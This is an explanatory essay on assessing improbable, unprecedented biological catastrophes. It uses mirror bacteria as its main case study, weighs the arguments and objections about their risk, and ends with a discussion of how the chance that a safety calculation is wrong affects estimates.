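# Judging extreme biological risks that are improbable, unprecedented and hard to imagine

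## What makes an extreme, unprecedented biological hazard hard to assess

An extreme biological risk is the possibility that a living organism, natural or laboratory-made, will do harm on the scale of a continent or the whole planet. Epidemiologists can study some of these risks from historical records, because plague, smallpox and influenza have each killed millions of people. Other hazards have never occurred, so there is no record to study. Experts don't agree on how likely they are or when they might occur, and the harm could be close to unlimited. Governments, funders and scientists still have to decide how seriously to take these hazards, but most of the usual tools for such decisions assume a history of similar events.

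The leading example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, as a left glove is of a right one. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants, according to the US National Academies' workshop record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Nobody has reported making one, and ordinary life cannot evolve into mirror life, so the hazard will exist only if someone builds one, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

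### Probability, severity and expected loss

Risk analysts usually start by multiplying an event's probability by its severity. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) treat risk this way in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of estimates of threats to civilisation. When several outcomes are possible, analysts multiply the size of each harm by its probability and add the results to get the expected loss. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) gives the example of an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths.

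Expected loss puts common small accidents and rare large ones on a single scale, where a catastrophe can look minor because it is so improbable. Hansson quotes a 1985 analysis of nuclear power in which the worst meltdown normally considered kills 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. That works out at 0.0005 deaths per reactor per year, about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

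A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that ten people die have the same expected loss, one death. Hansson argues that there can be moral reasons to regard one as worse than the other, and notes that advocates of precaution would give the large, improbable accident more weight than its expected loss implies. He adds that most people also care who runs the risk and who gains from it, which expected loss leaves out. Both objections matter most for a tail risk, meaning a risk whose harm lies in rare outcomes far worse than the usual ones.

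### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

Each of these sums needs a probability, and it is not obvious where to get one for a hazard that has never occurred. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases where someone can know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assemble such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". By that usage mirror bacteria are an uncertainty, not a risk, though hardly anyone outside decision theory now uses the words this way.

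Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. But he wrote of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and that they then behave as if they had a proper table of probabilities. Hansson calls the professional form of this habit the tuxedo syndrome. Analysts proceed as if they were at a roulette table when their position is closer to that of an explorer entering a jungle. The explorer knows about the tigers and snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and the jungle may well hold dangerous species that nobody has discovered.

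Knight thought that in a single case it makes no practical difference whether anyone could have measured the odds, because a person forms an opinion, turns it into rough odds and acts on them either way. He also thought that sensible people seldom treat a case as truly isolated, since they expect to meet others like it, except when a decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. An extreme biological hazard falls under that exception, because nobody can average out a loss that leaves no later decisions to make.

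Many analysts still assign a probability to a unique event. Beard and colleagues distinguish two ways to read it. On the frequentist reading, a probability summarises how often something has happened in repeated trials. On the Bayesian reading, it measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen, and the person revises it as evidence arrives. Only the Bayesian reading directly makes sense of the probability of an unprecedented event, but when evidence is scarce, the result depends mostly on the starting belief. Suppose two people read a study whose result is ten times more likely if a hazard is real than if it is not. If both reason correctly, the one who began at 1 in 1,000 moves to about 1 in 100, while the one who began at 1 in 10 moves to slightly better than even odds.

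Published estimates can differ by far more than that. Beard and colleagues cite two calculations of the chance that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. According to Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty*, many specialists still think that probabilities expressing degrees of belief are enough, provided the analyst checks how much the conclusion changes when the numbers change. Others follow Knight and maintain that some questions have no definable probability.

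Robert Lempert and colleagues define the harder cases as ones of deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American research organisation RAND, says this exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Mirror bacteria meet all three conditions. Biologists have no tested model of how such an organism would fare outside a laboratory, and no frequency from which to derive a probability. The question of values is also open, since WHO reports that scientists are still discussing which enabling research, if any, they should forgo. More data might narrow the probabilities, but it would not settle how much an abandoned line of research is worth.

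### Heavy tails

Even a long record of past disasters is not always enough to judge the risk, because a single disaster can outweigh all the others of its century, whereas the tallest person in a country barely changes its average height. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme events are common enough to dominate the average. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) places catastrophes in this class, as rare events that may be extreme outliers when they occur.

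The simplest model is a power law. Let L be the loss from an event, in units of the smallest event that counts. The probability that the loss exceeds some size x is then

$$P(L > x) = x^{-a}, \quad x \ge 1.$$

The exponent a fixes how fast the tail thins out. If a is 2, a tenfold rise in x cuts the probability a hundredfold. If a is 1 it cuts the probability tenfold, and if a is 0.5 only about threefold. To get the average loss, one multiplies each size by its probability and adds up, which is easiest to follow in bands:

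| Size of loss | Added to the average, a = 2 | Added to the average, a = 1 | Added to the average, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0018 | 2.3 | 68.4 |
| All sizes | 2 | infinite | infinite |

When a = 2, the amount each band adds shrinks fast enough that the total is 2. When a = 1, losses grow exactly as fast as their probability falls, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. When a is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. In general, the average is a/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1 and infinite when a is 1 or less.

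Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that models with an infinite mean often fit the data better, even though real losses are finite. Deaths, for example, cannot exceed the world's population of about eight billion. They list estimates of a between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquakes, along with a figure below 1 for pandemic casualties. An analyst can always impose a cap, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then vary or mislead. If a = 0.5 and L is the number of deaths, for instance, the average depends mainly on where the analyst puts the cap. It is about 179,000 deaths per event with a cap of eight billion, and about 18,000 with a cap of 80 million.

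If the mean is infinite, the average loss in a finite record swings widely. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average may be small in most samples but must occasionally be huge. (The exponent in that paper describes the density of losses and is larger than a by one, so its threshold for an infinite mean is 2.) A run of mild decades is therefore weak evidence that the long-run average is low. Nobody can estimate a for mirror bacteria, since there are no events to fit. The modest lesson that carries over is that where harm may be heavy-tailed, the worst event on record is a poor guide to the worst that is possible.

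### Rates and start dates

A probability also needs a stated period, because "one in a thousand" could mean per year, per experiment or ever, and these call for very different responses. If an event has a constant probability p each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

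People tend to miss how small risks accumulate. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gives an example in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), a review of the judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*. Perhaps one car trip in five million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. Both figures can be true if a person takes around 50,000 trips in a lifetime, which is fewer than two a day over 75 years.

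The 9.5% assumes that the hazard is present from the first year. If it begins only after 50 years, the probability over the century falls to about 4.9%, roughly the same as if the hazard were present from the start at half the annual rate. Over a shorter horizon, the start date can matter more than anything else. WHO reports an estimate that the capacity to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. If, for illustration, the 0.1% annual rate applied from the moment of first creation, creation in ten years would leave 20 years of exposure within the next 30 and a probability of about 2%, while creation in 30 years would leave no exposure in that period.

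Those dates concern when scientists might become able to do the work and don't predict that they will do it. The start date depends partly on whether people decide to go ahead, so it could never come. Assuming a constant rate is also a simplification, because the danger could change as the skill spreads from a handful of laboratories to many.

### Improbable, unprecedented, hard to picture

Someone who calls a hazard far-fetched may mean that it is improbable, that it has no precedent, or that it is hard to picture. A hazard can have one of these properties without the others. A large asteroid impact is improbable in any given year, but researchers can estimate its frequency from past impacts. A runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, one of Posner's cases, has no precedent and no known probability. People can easily picture such disasters because films have shown them, but, as Fischhoff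 observes in the Issues in Science and Technology review, they struggle to grasp the probabilities.

By contrast, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor was unfamiliar but, in the economist Thomas Schelling's view, not all that improbable once one assumed a decision for war. American planners had failed to consider it seriously. In a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling blamed a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". This mistake reinforces itself, because a contingency that nobody has studied looks strange and therefore seems improbable, so nobody studies it.

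Lack of precedent needs the most careful handling, because its value as evidence depends on whether the event ever had a chance to happen. Hansson recalls the fear that a new accelerator might create a phase of matter that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could dismiss it because particles from space constantly strike the planet with the same or higher energies and have not destroyed it. There has been no such natural test of mirror bacteria, since evolution cannot produce them by small steps. Their absence over billions of years is good evidence that they do not arise on their own, but almost no evidence about what they would do if someone made them.

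### Rounding to zero and being captured by a story

Two opposite errors follow from these confusions. The first, rounding to zero, is treating a very improbable event as impossible. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) traces the neglect of rare catastrophes to psychological habits and political forces, and stresses that societies cannot learn about them from experience as they do with common problems. The second error is letting a vivid story substitute for evidence, so that a disaster seems likely because it is easy to imagine. *Assessing Risk in the Absence of Quantifiability* (Keller, 2015) summarises research in which people overestimate rare but evocative risks and underestimate commonplace ones. People can therefore make either error about the same hazard, depending on whether they have heard the story and how well it was told.

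Polywater is a good example of a captivating story. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that this supposed new form of water might grow at the expense of ordinary water and destroy all life on Earth. Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson points out that if researchers had obeyed the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments and the mistake might have gone uncorrected.

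Nobody can heed every such warning, since almost any decision might lead to disaster through some unforeseeable chain of causes. Hansson's example is a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark, which might conceivably bring about a nuclear war, although leaving it unbuilt might do so just as well. He proposes four informal signs that an unknown danger deserves attention:

- acting is much more uncertain than not acting;
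- the thing is new in kind;
- no known limit in space or time would contain its effects;
- it would disturb a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that may never recover its balance.

The bridge example immediately fails Hansson's criteria, while mirror bacteria meet all four. But polywater would also have met them, judging by the letter in *Nature*. We can use Hansson's list to identify warnings that merit investigation, but not to tell which are true.

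Chemists could settle whether polywater existed by doing more experiments. An equivalent test for mirror bacteria would require making the organism. Outsiders could instead check the argument on paper, but some of the detail they would need may be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

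## Reasoning from mechanism: the thought experiment of mirror bacteria

Analysts have checked an argument of this kind on paper before and found the danger smaller than it first seemed. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that copy themselves from whatever material surrounds them. He reasoned that bacteria already multiply fast, and that a designed machine could be tougher and able to digest almost anything, so it might outcompete bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

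In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much energy self-replicating machines would need and how much heat they would give off. A swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and a faster one would run hotter and be easier to detect. Four years later Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers had no reason to build free-living replicators, because a fixed factory supplied with prepared materials would be simpler and more efficient. Neither analysis needed an experiment, and after them a runaway accident no longer looked like a likely by-product of the technology, though somebody could still build a replicator on purpose.

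The case against mirror bacteria starts with less speculation, because bacteria exist and we already know that self-copying things can work. We don't know for certain how a working organism would fare if every handed molecule in it were reversed.

### The argument in five steps

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out the case in a few pages of *Science*, with a 299-page technical report behind it. In general terms, it goes like this:

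1. Scientists will eventually be able to build a living mirror bacterium.
2. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria rely heavily on the handedness of molecules.
3. A mirror bacterium would therefore escape much of both.
4. It could find enough food to multiply outside a laboratory.
5. Once it had spread, nobody could remove it.

If all five hold, the organism could infect a very wide range of hosts indefinitely. The authors say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They call their analysis necessarily uncertain, and report that most of them began as sceptics and some had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves.

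Much of the argument rests on symmetry. A mirror bacterium in mirror surroundings should behave exactly like the ordinary bacterium it copies, because the chemistry is the same with left and right exchanged. That conclusion is about as secure as any in the subject, but it is harder to predict how the bacterium would behave in surroundings that are not reversed.

### Whether anyone could build one

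The chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, concludes in *Nature* that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science" (Zhu, 2025). Zhu's group spent nearly four years on a single mirror protein fragment, the longest yet reported. A living cell has hundreds to thousands of components, many of which nobody has characterised, and researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made parts.

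Adamala and colleagues don't disagree about the present. They describe the task as far more complex than any biological engineering so far. But Katarzyna Adamala, the lead author, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the remaining steps do not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, are more guarded about timing, since major obstacles sometimes become minor ones while simple-looking steps prove stubborn. (Vaughn Cooper is a co-author of the *Science* article, and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that promotes discussion of these risks.)

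This premise is extrapolated from progress in chemistry, which is decent evidence that the field is moving towards mirror organisms but a poor guide to when they could be made. If Zhu is right, the hazard is further off and may never arrive. A mirror organism would be no safer once it existed, though, and Zhu accepts that the properties that make mirror molecules useful could also make some mirror organisms harmful.

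### What depends on handedness

The second premise has the most direct evidence, because researchers can test it with molecules they already have. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments on how immune cells process mirror proteins. Normally these cells cut a foreign protein into pieces and display the pieces to other immune cells. Mirror proteins resist the cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Drug developers are relying on the same effect, since a medicine that provokes little immune response and is hard to break down will last longer in the body. In its summary of the warning, the American Association of Immunologists (2025) adds that almost all the microbial molecules known to trigger human immune sensors are handed.

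Sugars are a partial exception. Derda (2025), in *Cross-Chiral Recognition between Proteins and Glycans*, points out that glycans, the sugar chains that coat human cells and microbes, do not follow the strict rule that governs proteins and DNA. Glycans also help the body tell its own cells from foreign ones. Derda and others therefore suggested, in a letter responding to the *Science* article, that immune systems might recognise mirror glycans. Building on this, Zhu suggests that a whole mirror bacterium could provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins or DNA do in isolation.

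This is a good objection, because most of the experiments concern isolated molecules and the warning concerns an entire cell. Cooper and Sweere have a partial answer. They agree that the adaptive immune system, the part that learns to recognise new invaders, should in principle be able to bind mirror molecules. But to mount a response, it also needs alarm signals from the body's first-line defences and those cut-up pieces of protein, and both depend largely on handedness. An immune system might recognise a mirror bacterium and still fail to kill it. According to the National Academies workshop record, nobody has tested whether the body would make antibodies to the proteins on a mirror cell's surface.

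### How much a mirror bacterium would escape

Going from "most recognition depends on handedness" to "a mirror bacterium would escape most defences" is a large step, and David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article took it too quickly. AAI reports that he found the technical report more reasoned but felt that the article inflated the danger and said too little about the immune system's capacity to respond, the complexity of microbial virulence, and the many drugs already available.

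Some defences would probably still work. AAI mentions one branch of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes, and some antimicrobial peptides, which are small natural antibiotics. A sceptical set of slides published by the National Academies notes that such peptides often work through electric charge, which has little to do with handedness. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that scavenger cells can also swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without a specific receptor for them.

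Whether these remnants would be enough depends on how the defences are arranged. Cooper and Sweere distinguish defences in parallel, where a working one can make up for a broken one, from defences in series, where one failure disables the whole pathway. If five components each had an independent 50% chance of working against a mirror bacterium, and any one of them were enough to protect the host, the chance of protection would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If all five had to work, it would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. Real immune systems mix both arrangements, and nobody knows the proportions for mirror bacteria.

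Since direct evidence is missing, Cooper and Sweere describe two genetic disorders that each disable one important part of the immune system. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably impair more mechanisms than either disorder does. The comparison shows that losing a few immune mechanisms can be fatal, which counts against the hope that the rest of the system would always compensate. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that this is only an analogy. Some of the microbes that infect these patients have working tools for invading the human body, and a mirror bacterium's versions would probably fail.

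The slides emphasize that failure and conclude that a mirror pathogen would probably not be an effective one. They suggest that, at worst, it might add to the infections patients catch in hospitals, and that it is unclear whether this would be a catastrophe. Cooper and Sweere reply that a bacterium the body cannot clear needs no special weapons, because it could do harm simply by growing to a high enough density. The disagreement is therefore about whether a mirror bacterium could keep growing inside a host.

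Perrin is partly right about drugs. A few existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and chemists could develop others. But WHO expects treatment options to be limited, with no vaccine ready at the start and no guarantee against resistance. Antibiotics also normally work alongside the patient's immune system, and people with severely weakened immunity can die of infections even when the drugs are potent. The drugs would make the outlook less bleak for treated patients but would do little for wild animals and plants, which are too numerous to treat.

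Immune evasion is also a matter of degree. Khatri, in *A translational immunologist’s perspective on mirror organism*, associates complete evasion with sepsis and death, and partial evasion with chronic infection and disease years later. A new, slow, incurable infection would be bad for the world, but it differs from the scenario that made headlines.

The argument that mirror bacteria would escape their natural enemies is strong for some enemies and weak for others. Cooper and Sweere call bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, the most common cause of bacterial death. A phage reproduces by getting its host to read the phage's genes, which a mirror cell could not do. This inference follows closely from well-tested chemistry.

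It is much harder to predict how protists, the single-celled organisms that graze on bacteria, would affect mirror bacteria. The slides quote the technical report, which acknowledges that how protists find, engulf and kill their prey has not been well characterised. The slides add that many protists feed indiscriminately and some filter whatever drifts past. Cooper and Sweere respond that a protist might swallow a mirror bacterium but be unable to digest it. Both claims could be true, and it would take an experiment to find out what happens to an indigestible cell inside a protist.

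### Whether it could find enough food

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Many of the scientists who wrote the warning used to think the same, according to one of them, the synthetic biologist John Glass. They changed their minds after concluding that enough nutrients without handedness exist outside the laboratory.

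Some of the support is observational, since ordinary bacteria can live on such nutrients in the laboratory and, by symmetry, a mirror copy should too. This does not establish how well the copy would grow in soil or a lake full of competitors. The sceptical slides describe an experiment in which ordinary bacteria grew far worse on mirror-form nutrients, the reverse of the mismatch a mirror cell would face. The slides call this example extreme but predict a large growth defect in general. Cooper and Sweere also expect slower growth. They add that nobody knows whether the many foreign substances in a natural environment would poison a mirror cell, although limited research suggests that this happens only at concentrations higher than those in nature.

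Slow growth does not settle the question, because a population expands whenever births exceed deaths. Suppose ordinary bacteria in some habitat are in balance, with births and deaths both at a rate b. A mirror version loses a share g of that growth because it has less to eat, and avoids a share m of the deaths because its enemies cannot attack it. Its net growth rate is

$$r = b(1-g) - b(1-m) = b(m-g).$$

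A mirror bacterium spreads if the share of deaths it escapes, m, is greater than the share of growth it loses, g. One that grows at half the normal rate would spread where it escaped 70% of deaths and die out where it escaped 30%. This model leaves out a lot, including how food runs out as a population grows, but it shows what the two sides need to measure.

It also helps make sense of a dispute from 2026. The preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) used population models to ask whether mirror organisms could invade existing ecosystems. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* presented the result as a sign that natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild. Six people who co-wrote the technical report replied in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They observe that many of the main models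 give mirror and ordinary bacteria the same death rate. That sets m to zero in the equation above, so no mirror bacterium with a feeding handicap can invade.

When the preprint's models include a predator that eats only ordinary bacteria, invasion by mirror bacteria becomes possible and even likely. Agashe and colleagues say the preprint treats this as a special case that applies mainly to degraded ecosystems or unusually strong predation. They respond that viruses, grazers and rival microbes cause much of the bacterial death in surface waters, living soils and other rich habitats. Another model in the supplementary material, which includes chemical warfare between microbes, also predicts invasion under a wide range of conditions.

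Agashe and colleagues have a stake in the answer, but they seem to be right on this point, since they are describing what the preprint's own models do. The result depends on how much bacterial death in each habitat is handedness-dependent and how much of that death a mirror cell would actually avoid, so it doesn't show that invasion is likely in nature. Ellington's objection still holds in habitats where a mirror cell would avoid only a small share of bacterial death.

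### Whether anyone could reverse the spread

The last premise is the least tested. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators. Cooper and Sweere add that mirror bacteria would start adapting before native predators did. The bacteria would immediately encounter food of the opposite handedness, so natural selection would favour any that coped with it better. Predators would gain little from being able to digest mirror prey until that prey was common.

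Cooper and Sweere concede that many introductions might fail, but argue that one success would be almost impossible to undo. Treatments could protect small areas but would need constant renewal. A predator designed to specialize in mirror bacteria could not eradicate them from a well-mixed population, because its own numbers would collapse as its prey became scarce. Adamala and colleagues doubt that built-in safeguards would solve the problem, because the safeguards could fail and people could remove them.

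The preprint suggests that biodiversity might be a barrier to invasion, since a crowded ecosystem leaves little room for newcomers. Agashe and colleagues agree that diversity can make invasion harder, but point out that foreign species still invade tropical ecosystems, which are among the most diverse on Earth. Their point is fair but limited, because those invaders were plants and animals that could use the nutrients they found, and mirror bacteria might not be able to.

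Some of the evidence for persistence also comes from parts of cells rather than whole cells. In one experiment that Cooper and Sweere cite, researchers could still read mirror DNA after a year in pond water, whereas ordinary DNA lasted a day. This shows that the enzymes in pond water cannot break down mirror DNA. But a living cell can also die of drought or heat, and its handedness offers almost no protection against those.

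### What the scientists at the 2025 workshop disagreed about

Many of these doubts came up at the National Academies workshop in Washington in September 2025. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had requested the meeting, which included 26 presentations over two days. Participants reached no consensus, and the proceedings record what individuals said. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views varied on how mirror cells would behave in nature. Douglas Cameron thought that cells able to live on nutrients without handedness might be dangerous if they reached the environment. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism.

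Open questions remain about almost every step of the argument: how fast an immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, how they would compete for food, and which predators could eat them. Participants even disagreed about the immune response to mirror molecules, which researchers can study now. James Wagstaff called for a research agenda to narrow the disagreement among experts.

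Adams and the astrobiologist Lynn Rothschild also raised survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. What biologists know about how bacteria survive in the wild comes from lineages that survived, but the fossil record is full of organisms that died out. A forecast based on living bacteria may therefore make a newly built organism look more robust than it would be. The same bias can affect the comparison with invasive species, because invaders that die out quickly leave little to study.

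Survivorship bias is not enough by itself to justify scepticism about mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of a lineage that had survived, so its basic machinery would be sound, and the only doubt is how that machinery would work in surroundings of the opposite handedness. It would help to know whether mirror life ever existed. Zhu imagines discovering that mirror organisms have always lived in nature, which would be very reassuring because other life would evidently have coexisted with them. Cooper and Sweere think it plausible that life also began in mirror form but was outcompeted early on. That competition would have taken place long before animals and their immune systems existed, so we could infer little from its outcome about infection today.

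### What a thought experiment can and cannot establish

The history of mirror life shows how much reasoning from mechanism depends on which consequences people consider. People used to see mirror life's isolation from the rest of biology as an advantage. In *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026) recall that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it as a contained system for experiments that would not affect other life. In *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, Rigouts and Becker (2026) describe a similar hope that incompatibility with natural life could create an "ethical buffer zone" for risky research. These optimists started from much the same fact as the people now warning about mirror life. They noticed that a mirror organism could not easily feed on other life, but gave less weight to how hard it would be for other life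 to feed on it.

Thought experiments are good at finding oversights like that. They can show that an outcome breaks no known law, and that a safeguard people were relying on is missing or weaker than they supposed. People had relied on mirror bacteria starving, and researchers could see without building any that this safeguard might fail.

A thought experiment cannot supply a probability. David Relman, a Stanford physician and co-author of the *Science* article, said that the group had hoped to find a fatal flaw in its logic but could not, according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, an account of a talk at Stanford. That is some evidence for the argument, because the group included specialists in the relevant fields, some of whom had reason to want it to fail. But their failure to disprove it is compatible with a probability of catastrophe of 50% or of one in a million. The sceptical slides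 have the same problem. They call the probability hard to evaluate and then judge it "likely much lower than has been argued", although Adamala and colleagues gave no number in *Science*.

One way to get a number is to give each premise a probability and multiply. For five premises,

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5,$$

where each p is the probability that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. Someone who is 90% confident at every step gets a total of 59%. At 70% the total is about 17%, and at 50% it is about 3%. None of these levels of confidence would be absurd, yet the totals differ by a factor of almost 20. The result also leaves out whether anyone would choose to build the organism.

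People can misjudge an argument with many steps in both directions. A persuasive argument feels more certain than it is, because each step sounds reasonable and listeners forget to multiply the probabilities. A critic can make almost any conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument into more steps and treating them as independent. Two premises at 50% each give 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they are always both true or both false. Escape from predators and escape from immune systems are linked in this way, since both depend on how strictly living things respond to handedness.

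The five steps also describe only the worst case. Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts, confined to a few ecosystems, could still do unprecedented and irreversible harm. A step that holds only partly may therefore reduce the damage without preventing it. A full estimate would also have to include these milder outcomes, but nobody has published the figures needed.

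### Tests that build nothing dangerous

Since the premises are separate, researchers can test several of them without a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues propose studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and stress that such work should not produce mirror bacteria or the key components for making them. Workshop participants suggested testing mirror components that both sides had agreed on, in animals or in organoids (small, laboratory-grown pieces of organ-like tissue). They wanted to know how quickly the immune system responds and what happens after long, repeated exposure. Such work bears directly on the arguments of Derda and Perrin.

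Cooper and Sweere apply symmetry to food as well. An ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror nutrients faces the same mismatch as a mirror bacterium in the ordinary world, so researchers can measure its growth instead of that of a mirror bacterium, which nobody should make. The sceptical slides propose much the same comparison and criticise how few researchers have measured relative growth. The comparison would give an estimate of g, the share of growth lost. To estimate m, the share of deaths avoided, Cooper and Sweere suggest finding out which of the factors that limit bacterial populations depend on handedness, and how strongly. That would also show which of the preprint's models apply to real habitats.

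Such results could weaken the warning more decisively than they could confirm it. If common grazers readily digested mirror material, or if mirror glycans set off a strong immune response that led to killing, one of the main steps in the argument would be seriously in doubt. If grazers and immune cells ignored the material, the hazard would still be uncertain, because a living mirror cell might fail for reasons that tests on isolated molecules could not reveal.

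*Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* studied possible treatments by combining work on how handedness affects antibiotics with work on how it affects the immune response to small protein fragments. A reviewer raised this problem of parts and wholes, objecting that "mirror bacteria" served mainly as a concept to join two separate lines of research, and that parts of the discussion relied on hypothetical scenarios without robust experimental support. Better experiments on components would meet some of that criticism, but someone would still have to judge how the components would act together. Much can depend on that judgement, as the difference between defences in series and defences in parallel shows.

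## Safety calculations and the chance that they are wrong

Physicists have put an upper limit on the probability of some of their own doomsday scenarios, which biologists have not done for mirror bacteria. When Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start a new particle collider, three physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below about two in a billion per year. This doesn't settle the question, because the calculation might contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually much greater than two in a billion.

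### What a reported probability leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the mathematics of argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is itself flawed. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument about its probability is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so the total probability of catastrophe is the sum over those two cases:

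$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and ¬A means that the argument is flawed. An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument holds. To find P(X), readers also have to estimate P(A), the probability that the argument holds, and P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that a flaw would probably not mean disaster, and puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at one in a thousand too. Then

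$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The total probability of catastrophe is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Proofs that a catastrophe is impossible have the same problem, because they set P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero but don't change the error term, P(¬A)P(X|¬A).

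Correcting for the chance that a calculation is wrong matters only when the reported probability is very low. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to about 10.001%. The stakes also have to be enormous, because hardly anyone needs to worry about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues base their estimate of one in a thousand partly on retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would rise to between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is presumably higher.

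People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital studies imply that about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation, which allows for risk analysts being more careful than busy hospital staff.

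These figures are only a rough guide to any particular safety report. Most rounding errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, and a report on whether a machine will destroy the planet attracts more hostile readers than an ordinary article. But nobody has a large sample of such reports from which to calculate a better rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify an error rate as low as one in a billion.

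### Errors in theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, in its model or in its calculations. A theory is general background knowledge, such as the laws of gravity. A model applies the theory to a particular case, such as one asteroid's path past the Earth, and somebody has to decide what to include. The calculation then extracts a number from the model. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, and arithmetic slips have nothing to do with the other two, then

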